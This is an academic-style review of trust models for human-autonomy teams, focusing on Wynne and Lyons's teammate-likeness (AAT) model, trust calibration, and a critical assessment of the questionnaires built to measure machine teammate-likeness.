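# Trust models for human-autonomy teams: the teammate-likeness (AAT) model and the design of machine partners

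## What it means to trust a machine teammate

Trust models for human-autonomy teams are theories of how much a person trusts a machine partner, and why. They come mostly from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Most of them explain trust by the machine's attributes, such as how reliable it is, whether it seems to be on the person's side, and how openly it shows its reasoning. Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons set out the autonomous agent teammate-likeness (AAT) model, the best known of those that treat the machine as a teammate. Designers would like to start from the trust a team needs and use such a model to work out what to build. This requires care in settings like a cockpit or a field hospital, where too much or too little trust in a machine can kill people.

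### The autopilot and the wingman

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one autonomous agent who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that senses its surroundings, makes decisions and acts with some freedom from direct human command. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) includes agents that are only partly self-governing.

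*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a pilot to explain how trusting a machine teammate differs from trusting ordinary automation. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot with about as much thought as a passenger gives to pressing a lift button. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman (the flier in a second aircraft who protects the first). The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can easily check, while the drone has to respond to unforeseen events. The pilot must give up control, believing that the drone will help when needed. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a similar partnership in the US Air Force's Skyborg program, which envisioned cheap autonomous drones flying ahead of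 crewed fighter jets and taking the greater risks.

Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Both kinds of machine run on algorithms, so whether a machine counts as one or the other depends partly on the observer. Autonomy alone does not make a machine a teammate. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals and routes without having a social relationship with anyone, while Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws social responses from people despite having little or no autonomy. Lyons and colleagues say a team needs a machine with agency (the capability and authority to act), as well as communication, interdependence, a way for the person to understand the machine's intent, and shared mental models (compatible understandings of the task and of who does what). The AAT model covers similar concepts in six dimensions of perception,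 including agency and team focus.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A volunteer who follows a robot's advice in a laboratory game, and loses nothing if the advice is bad, is hardly trusting the robot in this sense. McKenna et al., in a meta-analysis of trust in robots, describe the person's vulnerability as a factor that researchers often overlook.

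*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an older paper about colleagues and managers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See called trust an attitude instead because they followed the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Perceived trustworthiness, or how far a person thinks the agent deserves trust, is a belief. Trust is the attitude that develops from such beliefs, and reliance is the behavior, such as accepting advice or handing over a task. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

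Mayer and colleagues divided perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how far the trusting person believes the other wants to do them good, selfish motives aside. Integrity means that the other holds to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Too little of any one can undermine trust. They used mentoring as an example. An employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a brilliant and upright manager who has no particular attachment to them, and a kindly mentor without ability can do real damage to a career. They also distinguished trust from predictability, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news without trusting that boss enough to bring it.

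Lee and See matched ability with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). The last match is awkward because an autopilot has no goodwill toward anyone. Lyons and colleagues read Lee and See as saying that a person who calls automation benevolent is really judging its designer. But they expect that people may come to believe that more autonomous machines have intentions of their own. It doesn't follow that designers should encourage this, since people can sincerely believe in a machine's goodwill and be wrong.

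The example of the pilot with the drone wingman shows how perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance can differ. Suppose she has read the test reports and believes that the drone is capable, that its rules of engagement are acceptable and that its designers built it to protect her. She therefore perceives it as highly trustworthy. But she has a low propensity to trust, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait, and her trust in the drone is still low at take-off. She relies on it completely anyway because the squadron has no other escort. An observer who recorded only her behavior would mistake this lack of alternatives for trust. The drone's actual trustworthiness may also differ from her perception of it, because the drone may have a sensor fault that neither she nor the test team has found.

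### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do in the situation at hand. People who trust automation too much misuse it by relying on it for things it cannot do, while those who trust it too little disuse it, rejecting help it could have given. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, putting the benefits of automation at risk. It is not always obvious whether a case is misuse or disuse, or whether the distrust is justified. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe SWORD, an armed robot that reached Iraq fully operational in 2007. Soldiers never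 used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. This looks like disuse, but the soldiers may well have been right not to trust the robot.

In a hypothetical example, an aid that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs is right on 90% of daytime pictures and 60% of night pictures. The analyst who uses it is right on 75% of either kind without help. With 100 pictures of each kind, an analyst who ignores the aid gets 150 of the 200 right. Accepting every answer from the aid also gives 150 (90 plus 60). Accepting its answers only on the daytime pictures gives 165 (90 plus 75).

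So an analyst who trusts the aid equally on both kinds of picture gains nothing from it, at any level of trust. This analyst may still look well calibrated, because expecting the aid to be right 75% of the time matches its overall accuracy. The analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is how closely trust follows the machine's strengths and weaknesses across functions and situations. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A person whose trust barely drops when the aid gets much worse has poor resolution.

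The arithmetic generalizes. For each kind of case, let *n* be the number of cases, *h* the person's accuracy alone, *a* the aid's accuracy and *r* the share of cases on which the person follows the aid. Provided that the person cannot tell, within one kind, when the aid happens to be right, the expected number of correct answers is

*n* × [*h* + *r* × (*a* − *h*)],

added up over the kinds. More reliance raises the score only where *a* is greater than *h*. Now suppose that the designer gives the aid a warmer voice, and an analyst who had used it only by day starts to accept its answers at night as well. Trust has risen, the aid is no more accurate than before, and the score drops from 165 to 150. With 50 daytime pictures and 150 night ones the drop is worse, from 157.5 to 135, and the analyst would have done better with no aid at all.

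Calibration does not guarantee a better result either. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) cites several experiments in which calibrated trust was not enough to improve performance. One explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine are good and bad at the same things. If an analyst were also right on 90% of the pictures by day and 60% at night, the team would score the same whether it used the analyst's answers or the machine's. Accuracy on one task can also be the wrong measure. *Human-AI Teaming* notes that people may sensibly rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

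### The general form of an attribute model

Stripped of detail, an attribute model has the form

trust = *f*(agent, person, situation).

"Agent" stands for the properties that the machine has or seems to have, "person" for traits and experience such as propensity to trust, and "situation" for the task, the workload, the team and the organization around them. In an early version proposed by Mayer and colleagues, trust depends on the trusting person's propensity to trust and on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Perceived risk then helps determine whether the person acts on that trust. Rival models differ over which attributes to include and how they combine. A designer controls only what the agent does and shows, not how the person interprets it. Konaev and colleagues quote a Center for Naval Analyses report on this point: trust "is not an innate trait of the system."

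Much of the early quantitative evidence came from two meta-analyses, which pool many studies into average effect sizes. Hancock and colleagues gathered 29 studies of trust in robots from 1996 to 2010, of which ten supplied 69 correlations and eleven supplied 47 experimental effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, extended the work to automation of every kind, with 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 pairwise effects from 30. In the table, *r* is a correlation, while *d* and *g* measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

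| Factors | Robots, 2011: *r* | Robots, 2011: *d* | Automation, 2016: *r* | Automation, 2016: *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Machine: performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Machine: other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Situation | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few | too few |

Hancock and colleagues mainly concluded that a robot's performance matters most for trust. They counted reliability, false alarms and failures as performance, and grouped personality, proximity and human likeness under the robot's other attributes. Performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation, compared with 0.03 for the other attributes. The gap was narrower in the experiments, where the performance figure rests on just two studies, against eight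 for the other attributes. Those attributes had an effect of 0.47 in the experiments, which don't support treating appearance as negligible. This is a problem for calibrating trust, because a robot's looks and manner can raise trust by nearly half a standard deviation without any change in what the robot can do.

The near-zero figures for the person deserve less weight. The −0.02 came from only two experiments, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88, and Hancock and colleagues themselves suspected that they had too little data. The 2016 results support that suspicion: with more studies, the experimental effect of the person came close to that of the machine. Another weakness is that researchers in the robot studies almost always measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction, which misses how trust changes over time. Schmutz and colleagues report that people tend to overestimate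 AI teammates at first and then lose trust in them, while trust in all-human teams builds.

These numbers describe robots and automation that could do far less than current agents, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The division into person, machine and context has lasted better. Kaplan and colleagues later analyzed 65 studies of trust in AI and found significant effects for all three, according to *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes a review of 24 studies closer to the team setting, in which trust rose with the agent's autonomy and transparency and fell when the agent was unreliable.

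Some of the newest pooled analyses are about acceptance, meaning willingness to use AI. *From Tools to Agents* covers 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies and found that perceived usefulness and expected performance influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. That fits Lee and See's chain from belief to intention, but people can strongly intend to use a system whether or not it is trustworthy.

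## The teammate-likeness model of Wynne and Lyons

Mayer and colleagues explained trust by how able, benevolent and honest the other party seems. Wynne and Lyons start instead from whether the machine seems to be a teammate or only a tool. They published their model in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (2018), which first appeared online in 2016. At the time, it was unclear how people perceived intelligent agents, or whether those perceptions fitted the categories psychologists use for human teams. An overview in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* calls their model "the essential theory" of how people perceive autonomous partners.

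Autonomous agent teammate-likeness (AAT) refers to both the perception and the model built around it. The AATS, with a capital S, is the questionnaire that measures the perception. Lyons and colleagues also write "AATs", with a small s, for the model's dimensions and scales.

### Can a computer be a teammate?

The idea goes back to research on desktop computers in the 1990s. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had run five studies in which people behaved socially toward computers, such as by being polite to them. In 1996 Nass, Fogg and Moon asked whether people would also form a team with a computer. They used two methods from social psychology to create a team. They gave the person and the computer a shared identity, such as a team color, and they established interdependence by telling participants that their results would depend on the computer as well as on themselves.

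In the 1996 experiment, participants in the interdependence condition felt more like part of a team, were more open to the computer's suggestions and thought better of the information it gave them. The computer was no more capable, but their feelings about it changed because their beliefs about the working arrangement changed. Shared identity alone had no effect. Rix (2022), in *From Tools to Teammates*, reviewed 31 empirical studies and concluded that team labels were effective only while another team was present.

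Eleven years later Groom and Nass argued that robots could not be teammates. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, lists what they thought membership of a team requires:

- sharing mental models with the others
- sharing a common goal
- putting the group's needs above one's own
- seeing interdependence as a good thing
- knowing one's role and fulfilling it
- trusting the others, and having their trust.

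The robots of 2007 fell short mainly because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. Groom and Nass recommended that people and robots make up for each other's weaknesses, and advised against simply replacing a person with a robot.

Some critics answered that these limits belonged to a particular generation of machines. McCarthy agrees and sees no reason to think the deficits are fundamental. Others thought that Groom and Nass required too much of a teammate. Handlers and dogs work as interdependent teams in search and rescue, and nobody expects the dog to understand the mission as the handler does. A National Academies committee similarly held that calling an AI system a teammate does not imply that it is human-like or equal to humans.

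Wynne and Lyons replied differently, arguing that Groom and Nass had described the objective features of teams, while the AAT model concerns what a person perceives. Someone may see a machine as a teammate even if it has none of the features Groom and Nass listed.

This is a good defense of the model as psychology, since a mistaken perception can still change what people do, but such mistakes are a problem for designers. If a rescuer believes that a machine understands the plan as she does, she may wait for help that it will never give. Groom and Nass's list describes the ways she could be wrong. Designers cannot avoid the problem by declining to call the machine a teammate. McCarthy advises them to assume that users will see intelligent machines as teammates whatever metaphor the designers had in mind.

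### The six dimensions

Wynne and Lyons define AAT as the extent to which a human operator sees an agent as "a highly altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronized agentic teammate", rather than simply as a tool. They derive six dimensions from these adjectives, each describing how the operator perceives the agent.

*Perceived agentic capability* is the sense that the machine can act on its own and has the authority to do so. A designer can build the capability, but the organization that uses the machine has to grant the authority. A delivery robot that finds a new route around a blocked street without instructions should increase this perception, as should a robot that can refuse orders. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents thought that autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that break certain rules of engagement.

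*Perceived benevolent or altruistic intent* is the belief that the agent has the person's interests in mind and intends to act on them. Lyons and colleagues illustrate it with two messages. In the first, a robot tells its partner that it will complete the tasks in area 3. In the second, it expresses goodwill by adding that it chose those tasks because they are important to the partner. They also report that people found a robot more benevolent when its stated intentions involved self-sacrifice. A machine can be programmed to say any of these things whether or not its software gives the partner's interests any weight.

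*Perceived task interdependence* is the sense that each partner needs the other to get the work done. A person should feel this more strongly when a robot holds up the other end of a heavy box. Rix describes other forms, including a shared reward and a task the team cannot do well without the machine. This dimension depends on how the work is divided, so a designer who controls only the machine may have little influence on it.

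*Task-independent relationship-building* is behavior that supports the relationship but doesn't directly advance the task, such as a robot asking how a colleague's weekend went. It corresponds to "emotive" in the definition, and Lyons and colleagues call it team focus. It may still help the work indirectly. Rix cites evidence that human-machine teams performed better after playing a cooperative game unrelated to their task. In *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, Blaha and Morris report on a survey of more than 1,100 users of smart technology, for whom a good teammate had to build human-like relationships as well as be reliable and competent.

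*Richness of communication* is the range of social and emotional cues in the machine's messages. A voice that sounds more urgent as danger gets closer is richer than a warning light. Conversation in ordinary language may also make an AI seem more human-like, and so more of a teammate, according to *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...*, a study that applies the AAT framework to simulated conversations. Richness is different from frequency. In one study of rapport that Lyons and colleagues describe, how closely an agent's behavior followed what the person had just done mattered more than how often the behavior occurred.

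A *synchronized mental model* is the sense that person and machine understand the situation in the same way and know what should happen next. A surgical robot that offers the right instrument before the surgeon asks should strengthen that sense. The two need not share all their information, which would overwhelm them both, and the person need not understand everything the machine does. Lyons and colleagues mention software agents that taught themselves to play a two-player spaceship game and developed an inexplicable habit of spinning as they flew, which did not hinder a human partner who was doing the shooting.

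It is not obvious how the six dimensions combine. Suppose people rate Paro, the companion robot seal, at 1 out of 5 for agentic capability and, generously, at 5 for everything else. Its average is 26/6, or about 4.3, which would make it highly teammate-like. But Lyons and colleagues call agency a necessary characteristic of a teammate, so the low agency score alone should rule Paro out. The definition joins its adjectives with "and", which fits better with treating agency as necessary, though the phrase "the extent to which" suggests that the scores add together.

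Reliability is missing from the list. Agentic capability comes closest, but Lyons and colleagues describe it as whether the agent can and may act, and an agent can act freely and be wrong most of the time. They say they assume the machine already does its job acceptably well when they ask what makes it a good teammate. That is a large assumption for a theory meant to help explain trust, since performance had the strongest correlation with trust in the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops a different scale for the feeling of being a team, treats competence as closer to a precondition: people are less likely to experience an agent as a genuine teammate if it seems incapable, however good the relationship.

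### Where trust comes in

In the model, characteristics of the person and the agent together shape the six perceptions. These perceptions lead to two groups of outcomes, which Wynne and Lyons call cognitive-affective (thoughts and feelings) and behavioral. Boundary conditions and other features of the context can strengthen or weaken these links, and the results of one encounter feed back into the next.

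Trust is an outcome in the model. *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* describes the machine's perceived role as something that "may ultimately impact trust and team effectiveness". If trust is an attitude, it belongs with the cognitive-affective outcomes, next to commitment to the machine, while reliance belongs with the behavioral outcomes. Propensity to trust is a trait of the person, so it comes at the start of the model.

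In symbols, let *A* be the agent's characteristics, *H* the person's, *C* the context and *P* the set of six perceptions. Then

*P* = *g*(*A*, *H*, *C*) and trust = *h*(*P*, *C*).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the general form of an attribute model, in which trust depends on the agent, the person and the situation. The AAT model adds that an attribute of the machine affects trust by changing how much the person sees the machine as a teammate.

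This claim is stronger than a correlation between teammate-likeness and trust. Suppose a designer adds spoken explanations to a machine, average perceived teammate-likeness rises by 0.5 points, and each extra point causes 0.4 points of trust. The increase in perceived teammate-likeness then raises trust by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If trust rose by 0.6 points in total, the other 0.4 came about some other way, perhaps because the explanations let people check that the machine was right. A designer who credited the whole improvement to teammate-likeness would be wrong about two thirds of it, and might put money into a friendlier voice as a result.

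The proposed cause, AAT, also partly overlaps with its effect, trust. Benevolence is one of the six dimensions of AAT, and in Mayer and colleagues' theory it is one of the three parts of perceived trustworthiness. People who score high on AAT will therefore tend to score high on perceived trustworthiness almost by definition. To show that seeing a machine as a *teammate* has an effect of its own, a researcher would have to find that the other five dimensions still predict trust after controlling for benevolence.

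### A rescue drone, one change at a time

In a hypothetical case, a mountain-rescue volunteer uses a drone to look for a missing walker. The drone flies the route she draws and beeps when its heat camera detects somebody. It finds 90% of people on open ground and 40% of those under trees, and it never gives a false alarm. The drone's designer tests one change at a time, removing each before trying the next.

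| Change to the drone | Perception it should raise | Effect on the chance of finding the walker |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses its own search pattern | Agentic capability | Better or worse, depending on the pattern |
| It says it will take the steep gully to spare her the climb | Benevolent intent | None, if it was going there anyway |
| It sends her doubtful images and waits for her verdict | Task interdependence | Probably better, if she has time to look |
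| It chats about last week's search on the way up | Relationship-building | None |
| It describes what it has seen, in an urgent voice, where it used to beep | Richness of communication | Little, unless she used to miss the beeps |
| It heads for the riverbank at dusk, having worked out that she will want it there next | Synchronized mental model | Better if it has guessed right |

For all six, the model predicts that the perception in the middle column will go up, the volunteer will see the drone as more of a teammate, and she will trust it more. But the right-hand column varies a great deal, and the model includes nothing that represents this variation.

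Take the chat. Before the drone flies over a sector, suppose there is a 30% chance that the walker is there. If the drone reports nothing on open ground, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

Under trees, where it misses 60% of people, the chance falls only to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%.

The volunteer should cross off the open sector and send people on foot into the wood. If a pleasant conversation has persuaded her to accept the drone's report in both places, the model has predicted her trust correctly, but the walker may die. To prevent this, a designer would need to know the detection rates and make the drone show her that its failure to find anyone under trees is only weak evidence that no one is there.

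The model also says little about trade-offs. When the drone chooses its own search pattern, the volunteer may lose track of what it is doing. Say that its agentic capability goes up by one point and its synchrony goes down by one. If *w* is the weight of a dimension in producing trust, the net change is

*w*(agency) − *w*(synchrony).

Trust rises by 0.2 if the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and falls by 0.2 if they are reversed. The model implies that both weights are positive but gives no value for either, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to make the change. It also gives no threshold, such as a score above which people stop checking the machine's work, though that might be the most useful number for safety.

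Changing the person is as important as changing the drone. A volunteer who has disliked robots all her life may think the same offer to take the gully is a gimmick. A designer cannot change the volunteer's past, but a rescue service could give her more experience with drones through training.

Whether teammate-likeness is worth having may depend on the context. Lyons and colleagues expect social perceptions to improve performance when the machine is highly autonomous and the work is highly interdependent. Factory robots that pass parts back and forth with a worker all day have a fair amount of autonomy, but the work should go smoothly without anyone thinking of them as human-like. The original drone is closer to those robots because it flies a route someone has drawn for it, while a drone that searches the far side of the mountain on its own, out of sight, is closer to the autonomous wingman.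 Lyons and colleagues argue that a person who sees no goodwill in a machine like the wingman will keep monitoring and second-guessing it.

Finally, the model includes a feedback loop, so the result of one search can change how much the volunteer sees the drone as a teammate in the next. If a foot party finds the walker in a wood that the drone had reported as empty, she will probably see it as less of a teammate. She may also see it as more of a teammate than its abilities justify if it finds someone by luck. The model allows for both effects but has no rate of learning, so it cannot predict how many good searches would make up for the bad one.

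### Propositions and what would refute them

Wynne and Lyons offered their propositions as a guide for future research. Put in testable form, the main commitments of the chain are these.

1. *What the agent is like affects how much of a teammate it seems.* This fails if people notice a change in its behavior and still see it as the same sort of partner. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, tested the case of agency, the claim that people feel more like a team with a more autonomous agent. A flat result there, with people who had clearly noticed the difference in autonomy, would count against the agency link and leave the other five standing.

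2. *What the person is like affects it too.* Evidence against this would be a large sample in which traits, attitudes and experience had no bearing on how people saw identical machines.

3. *Each of the six perceptions contributes.* A dimension is redundant if it adds nothing once the other five are known. The list is also incomplete if some seventh perception does better, and humanness is an obvious candidate, because people often mention it when they explain why a machine is or isn't a teammate.

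4. *Seeing a teammate increases trust and other favorable attitudes.* To refute this, an experimenter would have to raise teammate-likeness, hold the machine's performance constant and find no change in trust. A dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, reports that people had better feelings toward partners they considered teammates than toward those they considered tools, which is encouraging for the proposition but is not yet a result about trust.

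5. *Seeing a teammate changes behavior, and through it the team's effectiveness.* If people call the machine a teammate and go on treating it exactly as before, this is false. More reliance is not enough to confirm it, because people can have other reasons to rely on a machine. Lyons and colleagues describe a study of a route planner for drones in which compliance doubled once the planner showed why it wanted to change course. An earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared at the same time. The participants apparently had the reasons in front of them and no longer needed to go by trust.

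6. *Context alters these links, and outcomes feed back into later perceptions.* The second half is easy enough to test by following people over repeated encounters. The first half is a problem for the whole list, because a researcher who gets a null result for any of the other propositions can always put it down to an unsuitable context. Only a researcher who specifies the boundary conditions before collecting the data can rule out that excuse.

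## Measuring teammate-likeness with a questionnaire

The AAT model concerns people's perceptions, so testing it requires a way to measure them. Lyons, Wynne and two co-authors began by asking people to explain in their own words why a technology was a teammate or a tool. Wynne and Lyons then wrote the AATS, a questionnaire with a separate scale for each of the six dimensions.

### Teammate or tool?

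In a 2019 qualitative study, Lyons, Wynne, Mahoney and Roebke asked workers online about technologies the workers considered intelligent. About a third said theirs was a teammate. The researchers asked these people why, and asked the others what it would take for their tool to become a teammate. Four coders then independently sorted the answers into themes.

All six dimensions of the AAT model were prominent in the answers. Humanness, which is not one of the six, was also prominent, and it was the most common answer to the question of what a tool would need to become a teammate.

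It is hard to know what people meant by humanness. They may have used it as shorthand for the six dimensions together, since a machine that acts on its own, cares about its partner and talks easily is a lot like a person. Wynne and Lyons find this explanation plausible. Humanness may also be a separate perception that the model leaves out. Or someone who writes that a machine would have to be human may mean that no machine could ever be a teammate.

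If humanness sums up the six dimensions, a designer can work on those. If it is something separate, a face or a name might help. If people reject the idea of a machine teammate, neither approach will help much. The AATS cannot show which explanation is correct because it has no scale for humanness.

People are also limited in what they can report about their own judgments. Respondents who called their technology a tool had to imagine a machine they had never worked with, and they might react differently if they worked with one.

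### Sixty-five statements

Wynne and Lyons presented the first version of the AATS in 2019. They followed a standard procedure for building psychological scales, in which researchers write more statements than they need and then remove the weak ones. They drew on the theory, focus groups and the qualitative study to write 65 statements, with 8 to 13 for each dimension.

The respondents were 232 adult US citizens recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had experience with some sophisticated technology. Each described the most technologically advanced equipment they worked with or used regularly, then rated their agreement with the statements on a five-point scale.

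To check the scales, Wynne and Lyons calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements in one scale. Alpha is high if, for example, people who agree that a machine looks out for them also tend to agree that it wants them to succeed. For *k* statements with similar variances and an average correlation of *r* with one another,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

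Alpha is 0 when the statements have nothing in common and 1 when everyone's answers to them rise and fall in perfect step. By convention, .7 is acceptable and .9 is excellent. All six scales reached .7, but under the formula a long scale can do so even when its statements have little in common. The fourth column of the table therefore gives the average correlation between statements implied by each alpha.

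| Dimension | Statements at first | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Statements left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic capability | 10 | .75 | .23 | 7 |
| Benevolent intent | 10 | .91 | .50 | 8 |
| Task interdependence | 12 | .83 | .29 | 12 |
| Relationship-building | 13 | .89 | .38 | 11 |
| Richness of communication | 12 | .71 | .17 | 6 |
| Synchronized mental model | 8 | .80 | .33 | 5 |

The communication scale had an alpha of .71 largely because it was long. Wynne and Lyons later removed half of its statements. If the remaining six had the same average correlation of .17, their alpha would be only .55, although it may well be higher because they removed the weakest ones.

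A high alpha also doesn't mean that a scale measures a single thing. A scale could have 12 statements, six about a machine's voice and six about its speed, with answers that correlate at .5 within each group and not at all between the groups. The average correlation would be about .23, which gives an alpha of .78. A researcher who looked only at alpha would be satisfied with this scale, even though it mixes two unrelated perceptions.

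### Did the study find six dimensions?

Factor analysis can detect that kind of mixture. It starts from the correlations between people's answers and looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for them. In the example, it should find one factor for voice and another for speed. A statement's loading on a factor is how closely the answers to it follow that factor. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher uses the data to help choose the number of factors. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which statements belong to which factor, then checks how well this arrangement reproduces the correlations.

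Wynne and Lyons ran a separate exploratory analysis for each dimension. They reviewed the content of statements that loaded weakly or on more than one factor, then removed 16 of the 65 statements. They concluded that the results gave initial support to the model's six-factor structure.

That conclusion goes too far. An analysis of only the agency statements can show whether they belong together, but not whether they differ from the benevolence statements. If all 65 statements measured only how much people liked their machine, they could be divided at random into six groups, and each group, analyzed separately, should still produce one factor and a respectable alpha. These random groups would appear to have as much support as the six dimensions do.

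Wynne and Lyons also reported that the dimensions correlated fairly strongly, but not so strongly as to be redundant, and took this as a sign that they were distinct. But random error in two scales limits the correlation between them, even if they measure the same thing. The limit is roughly the square root of the product of their alphas. For agency and communication it is

√(.75 × .71) ≈ .73.

Two scales that measured the same perception with this much error would therefore correlate at only about .73, and could easily be mistaken for measures of two related perceptions. A better test would put all the statements into one confirmatory analysis and compare a six-factor model with a one-factor model. It would need a larger sample, since 232 people is fewer than four per original statement. Wynne and Lyons left confirmatory analysis and replication for a second study.

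They may also have read too much into the average scores, which fell near the middle of the scale, by taking them as evidence that people have fairly strong perceptions of teammate-likeness. On a scale that runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the middle is closer to indifference. A middle score could also be the average of two groups with different views. If a third of people averaged 4.5 and the rest averaged 2.25, the overall mean would be 3. A split like that would fit the qualitative study, where about a third of people saw a teammate.

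Because each person rated a different piece of equipment, a high score could reflect either a good machine or a generous rater. To learn which features make a machine seem like a teammate, a designer would need many people to rate the same machines. Wynne and Lyons did not report how AATS scores related to trust, so the study left the model's main claim about trust untested. They listed trust, commitment and team performance as subjects for later research.

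### Testing the scales with stories

Wynne and Lyons planned to validate the scales with short stories about "low-teaming" and "high-teaming" machines, and they published a study of this kind in 2021. Participants read stories about technology that was high or low on the AAT factors. They then rated it on the six scales and reported how much they saw it as part of a team and how committed they felt to it. Lyons and colleagues report that the scores changed with the stories as expected. Interdependence, richness of communication and relationship-building each predicted commitment even after the analysis accounted for the other dimensions.

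The scales needed to pass this test, but it is an easy one. Readers told that a machine puts its partner first may rate it as benevolent simply because they paid attention to the story. A harder test would vary one dimension at a time and check that only the matching score changed. That would help show whether people distinguish six perceptions.

The result for commitment only partly supports the model's claim that every dimension contributes, because Lyons and colleagues mention no unique link between commitment and agency, benevolence or synchrony. Commitment also differs from trust, and a reader who feels committed to a machine in a story risks nothing if the machine fails. Lyons and colleagues call the early AAT studies promising but say the full model needs more research.

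### Later scales for cooperation and teaming

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, by Christiane Attig and colleagues, introduces two questionnaires and tests their structure more thoroughly. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how well the machine cooperates, such as whether it made its goals clear. The statements come from a list of eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, including predictability, responsiveness to direction and knowledge of its own limits. The list also includes reliability, which the AATS lacks. The smart-technology users surveyed by Blaha and Morris also wanted a teammate to help when someone was overloaded.

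The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements. Three are about the team as a whole, three about the person's own contribution and three about the partner's. Attig and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 94 students who played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partner. Each student played with another person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. The table shows the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

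| Scale | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The two programs received clearly different ratings on most of the scales. The human partner's small advantage is harder to interpret because the researchers revealed whether the partner was a person or a machine before the students filled in the questionnaires. Some students may have given a program lower ratings simply because it was a program. That can't explain the difference between the two programs, since both were machines.

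The students rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. The three statements measuring it also had alphas of only .37 to .50 in the card game, well below the conventional minimum. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative regardless of the partner, though they add that Hanabi gives players little choice about cooperating. The statements worked better when 182 other people used a chatbot to check facts and could decide how much effort to put in.

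In all seven sets of ratings, confirmatory analyses supported dividing the teaming scale into three parts over treating it as a single factor. In three of the sets, though, one standard measure of fit was outside the range Attig and colleagues had set as acceptable.

The two questionnaires also overlap considerably. For the rule-based program, perceived cooperativity correlated at .83 with the sense of being a team. The scales had alphas of .94 and .88, so random error would limit the correlation to about .91 even if they measured the same thing. At least in this game, feeling like a team was hard to distinguish from judging that the partner was cooperating well.

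Attig and colleagues suggest that answers to individual statements could help designers. For example, if users rate a machine as communicative but unpredictable, its designers should work on predictability. This is a sensible use of a questionnaire, but the cooperativity scale may not be suited to it. The analyses mostly support a single factor, so a low rating for predictability may partly reflect a poor overall impression. Designers would also need to know whether higher scores go with better performance or fewer errors, which Attig and colleagues leave to future studies.

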